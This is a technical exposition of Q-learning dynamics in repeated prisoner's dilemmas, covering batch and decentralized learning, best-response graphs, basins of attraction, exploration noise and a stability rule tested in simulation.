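In practice, batches are finite, and learners sometimes get the best reply wrong. Meylahn (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, an earlier version of the same work, tested single batches with ε = 0.1. In each test, the correct reply was to copy the opponent's strategy. The table shows how often the learner found it in 100 attempts.

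| Rounds in the batch | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77% | 55% | 56% |
| 4,000 | 88% | 78% | 74% |
| 16,000 | 99% | 94% | 92% |

These learners started with Q-values close to the correct ones, so learners that start further off might need longer. A seller that changes its price once a minute would take 11 days to play 16,000 rounds and would revise its strategy only once in that time.

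### Decentralized Q-learning

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, turned batch learning into an algorithm with a convergence proof. (The journal version appeared in 2017.) Each learner repeats four steps:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, it follows its current strategy, except that it picks a random action with a small probability.
2. Meanwhile it updates a Q-table in the usual way, with learning rates that start afresh in each batch and shrink with each visit to an entry.
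3. At the end of the batch, it lists every strategy whose action has a Q-value within a small tolerance of the highest one in every state.
4. If its current strategy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise it still keeps it with probability λ, called inertia, and with probability 1 − λ it switches to a random strategy from the list.

The learner needs to observe only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. It needs no information about whether other players exist.

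The proof requires the game to be weakly acyclic. This means that from every combination of strategies, some sequence of steps leads to an equilibrium, where in each step one player switches to a best reply that improves their payoff. Games in which all players receive the same payoffs are one example. The graph may contain cycles, as long as a path leads from each cycle to an equilibrium.

Inertia lets the players take these one-at-a-time steps without agreeing on whose turn it is. With two players and λ = 0.5, if both want to switch, a given player switches alone with probability 1/4. So from any starting point, the players have at least some minimum positive probability of following a path to equilibrium over the next few batches, and if they fail, they get another chance. Once they reach an equilibrium, they leave only if one of them misjudges its best reply, which long batches make unlikely.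 Arslan and Yüksel prove that with long enough batches, the probability of being at an equilibrium eventually stays as close to 1 as desired. If the batches also grow fast enough, the strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

The guarantee requires exploration to be rare enough not to change anyone's best reply. Exploring in 10% of rounds can be too much, as in the earlier example of win-stay, lose-shift at R = 40 and δ = 0.9. The players must also start and end their batches together, which competing firms have no obvious way to arrange. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023), by Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, extends the approach to players who revise their strategies at different times.

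Arslan and Yüksel simulated a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The state indicated, with occasional errors, whether both players had cooperated in the last round. The players were at an equilibrium 26% of the time with batches of 10 rounds, 93% with batches of 100 and 99% with batches of 1,000.

Alongside the learners, Arslan and Yüksel ran an idealised process in which players knew their exact best replies. With batches of 1,000 rounds, the learners' strategies matched those of the idealised process only 69% of the time, and it took batches of 50,000 to reach 97%. Fairly short batches were therefore enough to reach an equilibrium, but often not the one that exact best replies led to. (The paper gives the state's error rate as 30%. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the error rate is below 25%, and the two processes could hardly disagree so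 often if defection were the only equilibrium. One of the printed parameters is probably wrong.)

### How players end up swapping strategies

Without inertia, two players who revise at the same time can cycle forever. Suppose one always defects, the other plays grim trigger, and δ is high enough for grim trigger to be an equilibrium. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so each player switches to the strategy the other is abandoning, and they swap again after the next batch.

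Meylahn drew the full graph for T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, with both players switching after every batch. At δ = 0.2, every pair of strategies leads to mutual defection within two steps. At δ = 0.4, grim trigger is also an equilibrium, and the swap just described appears. At δ = 0.8, win-stay, lose-shift joins them, and there are three cycles, one for each way of pairing two different strategies out of the three. (The text gives the last discount factor as 0.5, but the figure caption says 0.8. At exactly 0.5, win-stay, lose-shift would only tie with a better reply.)

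Meylahn attributes these cycles to simultaneous updating. Inertia breaks them, because sooner or later only one player switches and the two then have the same strategy. Updating in turns also breaks them. In Usui and Ueda's procedure, player 1 first learns a best reply to player 2's initial strategy, so player 1's initial strategy doesn't affect the outcome.

Players can't escape some best-response cycles, even with inertia. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives two examples of games that aren't weakly acyclic. One is similar to matching pennies and has no pair of fixed actions that is an equilibrium. The other has such an equilibrium, but some starting points don't lead to it.

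### Counting basins of attraction

In a symmetric game, a smaller graph with one node for each strategy and an arrow from each strategy to its best reply contains the same information. The memory-one prisoner's dilemma then needs 16 nodes instead of 256. A strategy whose arrow points to itself forms a symmetric equilibrium. Two strategies whose arrows point to each other form an equilibrium in which the players use different strategies.

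*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a result that Meylahn proved in 2025. If every strategy has a single best reply, a symmetric game is weakly acyclic if and only if this individual graph has no cycle of length three or more. Suppose, for example, that A's best reply is B, B's is C, and C's is A. If both players start with strategies on this cycle, every best reply keeps them on it. They can't reach an equilibrium, because that requires two strategies that are best replies to each other, and the cycle contains no such pair.

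The individual graph also gives the size of each basin of attraction. Following the arrows from any strategy leads to exactly one cycle or self-reply, so the graph splits into separate components. If the players start with random strategies, the probability that they reach a given equilibrium is the fraction of strategies in its component.

The reason is that when the players start in different components, one who switches alone moves into the other's component, and both then follow its arrows to the same equilibrium. If both switch at once, they only exchange components. Each player is equally likely to be the first to switch alone, so each initial strategy has an even chance of determining the outcome.

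Working out all 16 best replies for the running example with R = 40 and negligible exploration gives these basins:

| δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Starting pairs that cycle without inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16/16 | None | None | 0% |
| 0.5 | 15/16 | 1/16 | None | 12% |
| 0.9 | 13/16 | 1/16 | 2/16 | 32% |

At δ = 0.9, only grim trigger itself leads to grim trigger. Win-stay, lose-shift attracts one other strategy, its opposite, which defects after the players took the same action and cooperates after they took different ones. The remaining strategies lead to always defect, sometimes indirectly. Tit-for-tat, for example, points to always cooperate, which points to always defect. So although three strategies are equilibria for patient players, learners who start with a random strategy and switch directly to best replies end up defecting 81% of the time.

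The last column counts the pairs that start in different components. Raising δ adds cooperative equilibria, which creates more such pairs. Simultaneous learners without inertia are therefore more likely to cycle when they are patient.

The same method works in larger games. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports 101 equilibria across all discount factors in a game where two sellers choose among three prices and remember one round. Each seller has 3^9 = 19,683 strategies, and the two sellers use different strategies in 72 of the equilibria.

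### Merging four states into two

Martucci and colleagues simplified the prisoner's dilemma further by merging states. Their learners know only whether both players cooperated in the last round or at least one defected. This leaves four strategies and 16 pairs:

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After at least one defected |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D |
| Anti-grim trigger | D | C |
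| Always cooperate | C | C |

Win-stay, lose-shift is no longer available, because it requires different moves after mutual defection and after a lone defection. Tit-for-tat isn't available either, because its next move depends on who defected.

Three of the four arrows never change. Always defect and always cooperate point to always defect, as they do with four states. Anti-grim trigger also points to always defect, because it keeps cooperating with a player who keeps defecting. The graph therefore depends only on the best reply to grim trigger, which can be always defect, grim trigger or always cooperate.

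Unlike Decentralized Q-learning, Martucci and colleagues' algorithm changes strategies gradually and, within each batch, uses Expected SARSA, which takes the learner's own future exploration into account. Its equilibria are therefore best replies among strategies that keep exploring at the same rate. This lets Martucci and colleagues prove convergence in weakly acyclic games at any exploration rate, not just small ones, again with long enough batches.

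We can derive the best reply to grim trigger by comparing the two states. Let e = ε/2 be the probability that a player departs from its strategy in a round. If both players use grim trigger, being in the cooperative state instead of the other is worth

W = (1 − ε)(R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − ε))

The factor 1 − ε appears because accidents make the current state a less reliable guide to what happens next.

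After mutual cooperation, cooperating is the better action if

δ(1 − e)W > (1 − e)(T − R) + e(P − S)

The right side is the immediate cost of cooperating. The left side is the future benefit, which the learner gets only if the opponent cooperates too. After a defection, the opponent cooperates only by accident, so cooperating is better if

δeW > e(T − R) + (1 − e)(P − S)

If neither condition holds, the best reply to grim trigger is always defect. If only the first holds, it is grim trigger, and if both hold, it is always cooperate. Solving for δ gives the two thresholds in Martucci and colleagues' Proposition 14:

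δ₁ = [2(T − R) − ε(T + S − P − R)] / [(1 − ε)(2(T − P) − ε(T + S − 2P))]

δ₂ = [2(P − S) + ε(T + S − P − R)] / [(1 − ε)(2(P − S) + ε(T + S − 2P))]

Grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ lies between them. For T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2 and S = 0, one of the cases that Martucci and colleagues plot, the range is:

| ε | Grim trigger is an equilibrium for |
|---|---|
| 0 | δ above 0.25 |
| 0.01 | δ from 0.253 to 0.995 |
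| 0.1 | δ from 0.289 to 0.966 |
| 0.2 | δ from 0.338 to 0.962 |
| 0.4 | δ above 0.49 |

### Why very patient players abandon grim trigger

Above δ₂, always defect is the only equilibrium, because the arrow from grim trigger now points to always cooperate, and the arrow from there points to always defect. A very patient player facing grim trigger prefers to be forgiving, but once it cooperates unconditionally, its opponent does better by exploiting it. The list of contributions in Martucci and colleagues' paper mistakenly describes this as a region where only cooperation is an equilibrium. Defection is the equilibrium in both Proposition 14 and the later discussion.

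As with standard Q-learners, a forgiving player loses about P − S per round while it waits for cooperation to resume, and then gains R − P per round. But these learners also anticipate their own accidents, so they expect the restored cooperation to last only half as long as the wait. When exploration is rare, an extremely patient player therefore gives up grim trigger only if

R − P > 2(P − S)

In the case that Martucci and colleagues plot, the two sides are 0.6 and 0.4, so patience has an upper limit. In the running example, the right side is 26 and the left side is at most 23, so patience has no upper limit.

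Standard Q-learners do have an upper limit in the running example at R = 40 and R = 48, because they ignore their own future exploration and so overestimate how long restored cooperation will last. Whether patience undermines grim trigger can therefore depend on whether the learner accounts for its own future exploration.

### Another way to merge the states

Martucci and colleagues note that they could instead have kept win-stay, lose-shift, but the state would then have to record whether the players took the same action or different actions. The table is the same size and there are still four strategies, but the graph changes. Always defect and always cooperate both point to always defect. Win-stay, lose-shift and its opposite both point to win-stay, lose-shift.

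The next table compares the basins for four state descriptions at R = 40 and δ = 0.9. As before, exploration is negligible and the players switch directly to best replies, with inertia.

| What the state records | Strategies | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 100% | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Whether both cooperated | 4 | 75% | 25% | Unavailable |
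| Whether the actions matched | 4 | 50% | Unavailable | 50% |
| Both actions | 16 | 81% | 6% | 13% |

Recording both actions in the state lets learners represent more strategies, but most of the additional strategies lead to defection. A coarser state can therefore make a cooperative equilibrium easier to reach, as long as it keeps the distinctions that the equilibrium strategies depend on.

The two ways of merging states also lead to very different amounts of cooperation. Martucci and colleagues call grim trigger the cooperative equilibrium because it produces more mutual cooperation than always defect does. But grim-trigger players rarely return to cooperation after an accidental defection, so with constant exploration at ε = 0.01 they both cooperate in only 0.25% of rounds, compared with 98% for win-stay, lose-shift. A larger basin for grim trigger therefore does not mean much more cooperation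 if players keep exploring.

### Gradual updating changes the basins

So far, players have switched straight to a best reply. In Martucci and colleagues' algorithm, a player instead keeps one table that determines its actions and learns a second one during each batch. At the end of the batch, each entry in the first table moves a fraction α of the way toward the corresponding entry in the second. The player changes its action in a state only when the order of the two entries in that row reverses. With α = 1, the player switches straight to a best reply, as before.

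Gradual updating doesn't change the equilibria or best replies, but it affects which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose one player always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each player's best reply is to copy the other, so the outcome depends on who changes first. If players jump directly to their best replies, each equilibrium has a 50% chance.

With gradual updating, how quickly a player switches strategy depends on the gaps between Q-values in the row for mutual cooperation, the only row that has to change. The correct values in this row favour cooperating by g points against grim trigger and defecting by a points against always defect. When α is small, an always-defect player whose table initially favours defecting by x points takes time proportional to log(1 + x/g) to switch, and a grim-trigger player whose table initially favours cooperating by y points takes time proportional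 to log(1 + y/a). The player whose correct values are further apart therefore tends to switch first.

If x and y are uniformly distributed over the same range, the probability of reaching grim trigger is

1 − a/(2g) if g is at least a, and g/(2a) otherwise

In the running example with R = 40 and negligible exploration, a is always 13, while g rises from 5 points at δ = 0.5 to 125 at δ = 0.9.

The next table gives the results for small α and very low inertia. The last column applies Martucci and colleagues' bounds to players who are equally likely to start in any of the 16 pairs.

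| δ | Probability of reaching grim trigger when one player uses it and the other always defects | Probability from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 17–53% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 26–62% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 31–67% |
| 0.99 | 99.6% | 33–69% |
| Direct jumps, any δ above 0.4 | 50% | 25% |

The best replies do not change between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, so δ makes no difference to players who jump directly to a best reply. But raising δ makes grim trigger much easier for gradual learners to reach.

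(The formula assumes that the initial gaps are uniformly distributed. If the Q-values themselves are independent and uniform, small gaps are more common. The first column then becomes 23% at δ = 0.5 and 93% at δ = 0.9, so the conclusion is the same.)

Gradual updating also creates new routes to grim trigger. A player that always cooperates and faces a defector has to change its action in both states. With a direct jump, it changes both at once and always defects. With gradual updating, it may first change only its action after a defection, which makes it a grim-trigger player. If its opponent switches to grim trigger before the player makes the second change, both stay at grim trigger.

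Martucci and colleagues prove that whenever grim trigger is an equilibrium, its basin lies between 1/16 and 3/4, whatever the learning rate and inertia. For very patient players who rarely explore, slow updating raises the guaranteed minimum to as much as 3/8 when payoffs are favourable, compared with 1/4 for direct jumps. They also ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of parameters, using exact Q-values. In one setting, slowing the updates increased the basin by almost 150%, to around 60%. Inertia had little effect by comparison.

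Slow updating can also favour defection. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.5, S = 0 and ε = 0.05, if one player starts with grim trigger and the other with always defect, the formula gives a 6% probability that they reach grim trigger at δ = 0.5 and a 90% probability at δ = 0.95. With direct jumps, the probability would be 50% in both cases. Slowing down updates to make learning more stable may therefore make either cooperation or defection more likely, depending on the payoffs and the discount factor.

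Ordinary Q-learning also changes its table in small steps, so it resembles gradual updating more than direct jumps. But it learns from individual noisy rounds, while these calculations use exact Q-values. The basin sizes are therefore only a guide to the direction of the effect in ordinary Q-learning, not a forecast of its results.

### When the environment keeps the record

Learners can also respond to past behaviour without remembering any actions, if those actions change the environment. Geng and colleagues study a donation game with a productive state and a degraded state. Cooperating always costs c, but it gives the other player b_A in the productive state and only b_B in the degraded one. The next round takes place in the productive state if both players cooperate, and in the degraded state otherwise. The players observe only the current state.

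The state contains the same information as in Martucci and colleagues' game, since the environment is productive exactly when both players cooperated in the previous round. The difference is that the state now affects payoffs directly. Without exploration, two cooperative strategies can be equilibria:

- Cooperating only in the productive state is an equilibrium if **δ > c/b_A**.
- Cooperating in both states is an equilibrium if **δ > c/(b_A − b_B)**.

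The first strategy works like grim trigger. Defecting in the productive state saves c once, but both players then defect for good, so the defector loses b_A − c in every later round. Like grim trigger, it also rarely recovers from an accident.

The second strategy is unconditional cooperation. It is never an equilibrium in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can be one here because defection degrades the environment. A player who defects saves c now but plays the next round in the degraded state, where the opponent's cooperation is worth b_A − b_B less. If this loss, multiplied by δ, exceeds c, cooperating is better even though the opponent never retaliates. After an accidental defection, both players continue to cooperate and the environment recovers after one degraded round.

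For b_A = 4, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the thresholds for δ are 0.25 and 0.5. When δ is between them, direct best replies from random initial strategies lead to the conditional strategy 25% of the time and to always defect 75% of the time. Above 0.5, each cooperative strategy has a 25% basin of attraction and always defect has 50%. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, learners who began by defecting learned to cooperate in both states. Direct best replies cannot explain that change, because always defect is still an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues attribute it to random variation in the finite samples the learners update from.

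## Constant exploration and the share of time spent cooperating

Geng and colleagues' learners eventually switched from always defecting to cooperating, although two learners with accurate tables would have no reason to switch. Tables are never perfectly accurate while learning continues. Players who keep exploring sometimes go through an unlikely run of rounds that reverses the order of two Q-values and so changes their strategies.

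Suppose that R = 48, α = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, and both players always defect. After DD, the Q-value of cooperating is about 13 points below that of defecting, because a lone cooperator gets 12 instead of 25. If both players happen to explore by cooperating in the same round, each gets 48 and the gap shrinks to 7.6. A second joint exploration cuts it to 3.0, and after a third, cooperating has the higher Q-value. Both players then cooperate after DD, and more joint exploration after CC can complete the move to win-stay, lose-shift.

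Three joint experiments after DD, with no lone cooperation in between, occur about once every 700,000 rounds. At α = 0.05, the same reversal takes nine in a row, which would almost never happen. (Less perfect runs can also reverse the order, so these figures only illustrate the scale.)

Random exploratory moves can also end cooperation, so learners that never stop exploring keep moving between equilibria. The relevant measure is then the share of time they spend playing each pair of strategies, called its occupation time.

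### How much noise helps

Barfuss and Meylahn separated the effect of this noise from the effects of incentives and starting tables. They used two prisoner's dilemmas with R = 1 and P = 0, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 and the other with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. Their players had memory-one states and learned by Expected SARSA, mostly with δ = 0.99. They compared three kinds of learning:

- **Direct best replies.** Both players know the exact Q-values and switch to their best replies at the same time. At most 4 of the 256 starting pairs lead to win-stay, lose-shift, or 1.6%. (This fits the best-response graph for the running example, where 2 of the 16 strategies lead there. Both players start with one of those two with probability (2/16)².)
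- **Gradual learning without noise.** Each entry moves a fraction α of the way toward its exact average target. From 250 random starting tables, at most 40–50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only when α and ε were both below about 0.1.
- **Gradual learning with noise.** The players learn from batches of K actual rounds. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.3 and K = 2,048 or 4,096, the share of 1,000 pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%.

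The 4,096 rounds in a batch are spread very unevenly over the table, so luck does not average out for every entry. When two always-defect players use ε = 0.1, each cooperates after DD about 185 times per batch. They reach CC only about ten times per batch, and each cooperates there about once every two batches, so a change to the entry for cooperating after CC usually depends on a single round.

The noise therefore roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation, although the two figures come from different settings. The noise-free figure is the highest over many combinations of α and ε. At α = 0.3, more than half of the noise-free starts led to always defect, so a comparison at equal settings would show a larger effect. The size of the effect also depends on when we measure it, because a pair that reaches an equilibrium without noise stays there, while pairs with noise kept leaving always defect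 and grim trigger for win-stay, lose-shift, whose share kept rising.

In further runs of two million rounds, almost all pairs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift in a large share of the settings. Few pairs did at ε = 0.3, and very low exploration rates slowed learning.

Geng and colleagues derive how the noise depends on batch size. If a batch contains B sampled rounds and a fraction π of them involve a given entry, the variance of the update to that entry is approximately

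α²v / (Bπ)

where v is the variance of the evidence from one round. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of B, so a batch four times as long has half the noise.

The time it takes to escape from an equilibrium is much more sensitive to batch size. For a stateless learner that plays against a copy of itself in a stag hunt, Geng and colleagues show that the expected number of batches before it escapes grows roughly as

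exp(BG² / (ασ²))

Here G is the gap between the two Q-values at the equilibrium, and σ measures how much chance in single rounds changes that gap. The simulations used a game with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and set α = ε = 0.1. By this formula, adding ten rounds to each batch makes the learner stay in mutual defection about 100 times as long. In the simulations, learners that started by defecting did reach cooperation sooner with smaller batches.

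Smaller batches add noise, which helps learners leave cooperative equilibria as well as uncooperative ones. Their effect on cooperation therefore depends on which equilibrium is easier to leave. In Barfuss and Meylahn's repeated games, changing the batch size K between 1,000 and 10,000 had no consistent effect on cooperation.

### Learners return to every best reply

Meylahn and Schäfer study this question for ordinary Q-learners that have memory-one states, update after every round, and keep α and ε constant. Work on stochastic stability addresses a similar question for stateless learners, but in the limit as exploration goes to zero.

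Their theorem shows that these learners do not stay at any equilibrium forever if α is small enough. Because the opponent explores, there is some chance that its actions over the next K rounds will match any given strategy, whatever the opponent's table contains. If K is large and α is small, the learner's table then gets close to the correct values against that strategy, so the learner adopts the best reply. The probability that this happens to both players at the same time is at least some positive number that does not depend on the current tables, so it happens infinitely often.

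The learners therefore keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy, even if the pair is not an equilibrium. For example, always cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat for patient players, so two patient learners will sometimes both cooperate unconditionally.

The theorem requires extremely slow learning. The proof allows learning rates up to

α = 2D²(1 − δ)² / (D²(1 − δ)² + 4096δ²)

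where D is the smallest gap between two Q-values against any opponent strategy, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and Q-values multiplied by 1 − δ. With R = 48, δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, this limit is below 4 in 100 million, and the coincidences in the proof would have to continue for hundreds of millions of rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer's main simulations use learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2. The theorem shows that learners can always get from one equilibrium to another, but the switches in the simulations must come from much shorter runs of luck.

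The process can return to a pair infinitely often without spending a stable share of its time there. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the shares converge to the same values from every starting table. One way to prove this would be to show that the process is strong Feller, which roughly means that two almost identical tables lead to almost completely overlapping distributions of later tables. They write that it is unclear whether the process has this property. It appears not to, because each round has only four possible outcomes, so two slightly different tables generally lead to separate sets of later tables. As they note, the conjecture could still be true, and random noise in the payoffs would probably remove the difficulty.

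### The smallest gap as a measure of stability

Meylahn and Schäfer cannot calculate the long-run shares, so they use a rule of thumb. Learners leave an equilibrium when chance reverses the order of two Q-values in some state, which happens most easily in the state where the gap between them is smallest. They therefore compare the smallest gap in each equilibrium and treat the equilibrium where it is larger as more stable. They compare always defect with win-stay, lose-shift and leave out grim trigger, because its players rarely return to cooperation after an accident.

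When exploration is negligible, the gap for always defect is P − S in every state. For win-stay, lose-shift, the gap after CC or DD is δ(R − P) − (T − R), and the gap after CD or DC is larger. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore more stable if

δ(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S

which gives

**δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P)**

Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium whenever the gap is above zero, but it is more stable than always defect only when the gap is above P − S. A lower S therefore does not affect whether win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, but it makes defection harder to leave.

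In the running example with R = 48, the threshold is 15/23, or 0.65, although win-stay, lose-shift is already an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.09. With R = 40, the formula gives 1.53, so no discount factor is high enough. The gap for win-stay, lose-shift is then at most 5 points, while the gap for always defect is 13. Learners with R = 40 and δ = 0.9 therefore have a cooperative equilibrium when exploration is rare, but the rule predicts that they will spend most of their time defecting.

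With exploration, the condition becomes

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

At R = 48, this gives the following thresholds:

| ε | δ at which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | δ at which it is more stable than always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Above 0.09 | Above 0.65 |
| 0.01 | Above 0.09 | Above 0.67 |
| 0.05 | Above 0.11 | Above 0.74 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.14 | Above 0.84 |
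| 0.15 | Above 0.18 | Above 0.96 |
| 0.2 | Above 0.23 | Never |

Exploration barely affects whether cooperation is an equilibrium in this game, but it strongly affects the stability threshold. When ε is above about 0.165, the rule predicts that even the most patient learners mostly defect.

The formula depends on the payoffs only through the ratio (R − P)/(T − S), which compares the gain from mutual cooperation with the full range of payoffs. When exploration is negligible, the ratio has to exceed 1/(1 + δ), so even very patient learners need the gain from cooperation to be more than half of the range. In the running example the range is 38 points, so the gain has to be more than 19 points, which means R has to be above 44.

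The rule leaves out differences in noise. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, but acknowledge that the Q-values can still fluctuate by different amounts. Geng and colleagues' formula for stateless learners shows that these differences can matter. In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the gap is 1 for cooperation and 2 for defection, so comparing the gaps alone favours defection. But defection is also much noisier, and dividing each squared gap by its noise gives 1 for cooperation and 0.25 for defection, so cooperation lasts longer.

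In the running example, noise seems to hinder cooperation slightly. At R = 48 and δ = 0.85, an accident by a win-stay, lose-shift opponent after CC changes the evidence for cooperating by 56 points and the evidence for defecting by 5. For an always-defect opponent, the figures are 36 and 25. When the two entries are combined, the fluctuations are about a quarter larger against win-stay, lose-shift than against always-defect, so the true threshold may be somewhat higher than the rule's estimate.

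### Testing the rule

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of parameters. They fixed T at 1 and S at 0 and used 380 combinations of R and P. They set α and ε each to 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and δ to 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85. When rescaled this way, the running example with R = 48 has R = 0.95 and P = 0.34, which is inside the range they tested.

For each combination they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds, each from a different starting table. One table had every entry set to the highest payoff, and another had every entry set to the lowest. Three held the correct Q-values for always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift, and the other five held random values.

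They tracked five cases in which both players use the same strategy. Three of the strategies counted as cooperative: win-stay, lose-shift; always cooperate; and anti-grim trigger, which in their paper means cooperating only after mutual defection. The other two, always defect and grim trigger, counted as uncooperative. Together, the five cases covered 77–90% of the time on average, depending on α and ε. They classified a setting as cooperative if the cooperative strategies took up more than half of that time.

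They scored the predictions with the macro F1 score. The F1 score for an outcome combines precision (the share of settings predicted to have that outcome that really had it) and recall (the share of settings with that outcome that the rule identified). The macro score averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so always predicting defection would score at most 0.5, even if defection were much more common. This matters because the rule predicts cooperation in a minority of settings. At ε = 0.1, it does so for 17% of the payoff combinations at δ = 0.55 and 28% at δ = 0.85.

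Meylahn and Schäfer report macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95. The score was between 0.91 and 0.92 for each combination of α and ε, and lower at higher discount factors. Moving the boundary in either direction made the predictions worse. This is strong evidence for such a simple rule, especially since they derived it from the Bellman equations without fitting it to the simulations.

The score depends on what counts as cooperation, however. Two players who both use anti-grim trigger spend about half their time in mutual defection, but the strategy-based measure counts all of that time as cooperative. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore repeated the test using the players' actual actions:

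| A setting counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Mutual defection takes up less than half of the rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation takes up at least half of the rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation is more than half as common as under permanent win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7–0.9 |

Mutual cooperation in half of all rounds is a demanding threshold when players explore this much. At ε = 0.2, two players who never abandoned win-stay, lose-shift would both cooperate in only 67% of rounds. In settings where the rule predicts cooperation, one learner cooperated while the other defected in a substantial share of rounds, and they took the two roles equally often. The rule therefore predicts when mutual defection stops being the main outcome better than it predicts when mutual cooperation becomes the main outcome.

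Grim trigger was almost absent, even though it is an equilibrium in many of these settings. The smallest gaps help explain this. Here they are for R = 48 and ε = 0.1:

| δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.85 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| 0.95 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 14.5 |

Against grim trigger, cooperating after mutual defection (DD) has a small chance of restoring mutual cooperation, and a patient player values that chance more. Patience therefore makes grim trigger less stable and win-stay, lose-shift more stable.

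### Why the test stops at a discount factor of 0.85

The long-run shares can be observed only if learners switch often enough that their starting tables no longer affect the result. To find out when this happens, Meylahn and Schäfer ran the ten starting tables with values of α and ε from 0.01 to 0.20. They accepted a setting if every occupation time differed by less than 5 percentage points between starts after 200 million rounds. Settings with low α and low ε did not meet this criterion, so they kept both at 0.1 or higher in the main test. When they tried the rule at α = ε = 0.025, the macro F1 score fell to 0.82, and the rule correctly identified only 64% of the settings with one of the two outcomes.

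Settings with higher δ were also harder to assess. At δ = 0.85, many learners stayed with one pair of strategies for very long periods and then switched abruptly, so even 200 million rounds could give a misleading average. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore left out higher discount factors. (A seller that changed its price once a minute would need 380 years to play 200 million rounds, so even in the accepted settings the starting table could matter for as long as a firm cares about.)

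Their other reason was that Q-value estimates become noisier as δ approaches 1. The simplest case is a learner with one state, one action and random payoffs with variance v. If α is constant, the estimate keeps fluctuating with variance

αv / ((1 − δ)(2 − α(1 − δ)))

which is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.4 times that of a single payoff at δ = 0.5, 0.7 times at δ = 0.85 and 2.7 times at δ = 0.99. The gaps between Q-values grow much less, or not at all. When learning rates shrink over time, the variance grows even faster with δ, in proportion to the square of 1/(1 − δ), according to *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020).

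A high discount factor can slow Q-learning even for a single learner in a fixed environment. *Fastest Convergence for Q-learning* (2017) compares six versions of Q-learning on a problem with six states. All six did reasonably well with a discount factor of 0.8, but at 0.99 only Zap Q-learning came close to solving the Bellman equations within a million steps.

But noisy estimates don't always change which action looks best. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* points out that an error that raises or lowers every entry by the same amount leaves the best action unchanged. If we ignore such errors, the variance of a modified algorithm called relative Q-learning stays bounded as δ approaches 1. Ordinary ε-greedy learners get only part of this benefit because they update the greedy action's entry much more often than the other action's, so an error in the greedy action's entry takes time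 to reach the other.

More noise should make learners switch more often, so noise alone cannot explain why patient learners switch so rarely. One likely reason is that patience makes win-stay, lose-shift harder to leave, as the table of gaps shows. Another is that the whole Q-table has to adjust after a switch. At R = 48, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 153 points more than permanent mutual defection when δ = 0.85 and 2,300 points more when δ = 0.99, and a patient learner's Q-values take longer to change by this amount.

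Whether the rule holds for patient learners is therefore an open question, and at R = 48 and ε = 0.1 it predicts mostly cooperative play only above δ = 0.84, almost exactly where the test ends. Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations at δ = 0.99 provide some indirect evidence. For Expected SARSA, the same comparison of gaps gives

δ > (T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)²(R − P))

At ε = 0.1, the thresholds for Barfuss and Meylahn's two games are 0.86 and 0.62, so the rule correctly predicts that most pairs will cooperate. At ε = 0.3, both thresholds are above 1, and cooperation was indeed rare, even though win-stay, lose-shift was still an equilibrium. The rule does less well at ε = 0.2, where it favours cooperation in only one game, although Barfuss and Meylahn list 0.2 among the exploration rates at which learners cooperated often and quickly. They also measured how many pairs were cooperating after at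 most a few million rounds, which may differ from the long-run share of time spent cooperating that the rule is meant to predict.

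## Prisoner's dilemma simulations compared with human players

Most simulations measure what the learners do when training ends, because long-run shares take so many rounds to measure. Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran some of the earliest of these simulations in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their Q-learners played either a fixed tit-for-tat opponent or another Q-learner. They varied how many past rounds a learner could see, whether it stored its values in a table or a neural network, and how long it explored. Every learner found a best reply to tit-for-tat. All of them had trouble against another learner, and the ones that did best used tables, saw more past rounds and explored for longer.

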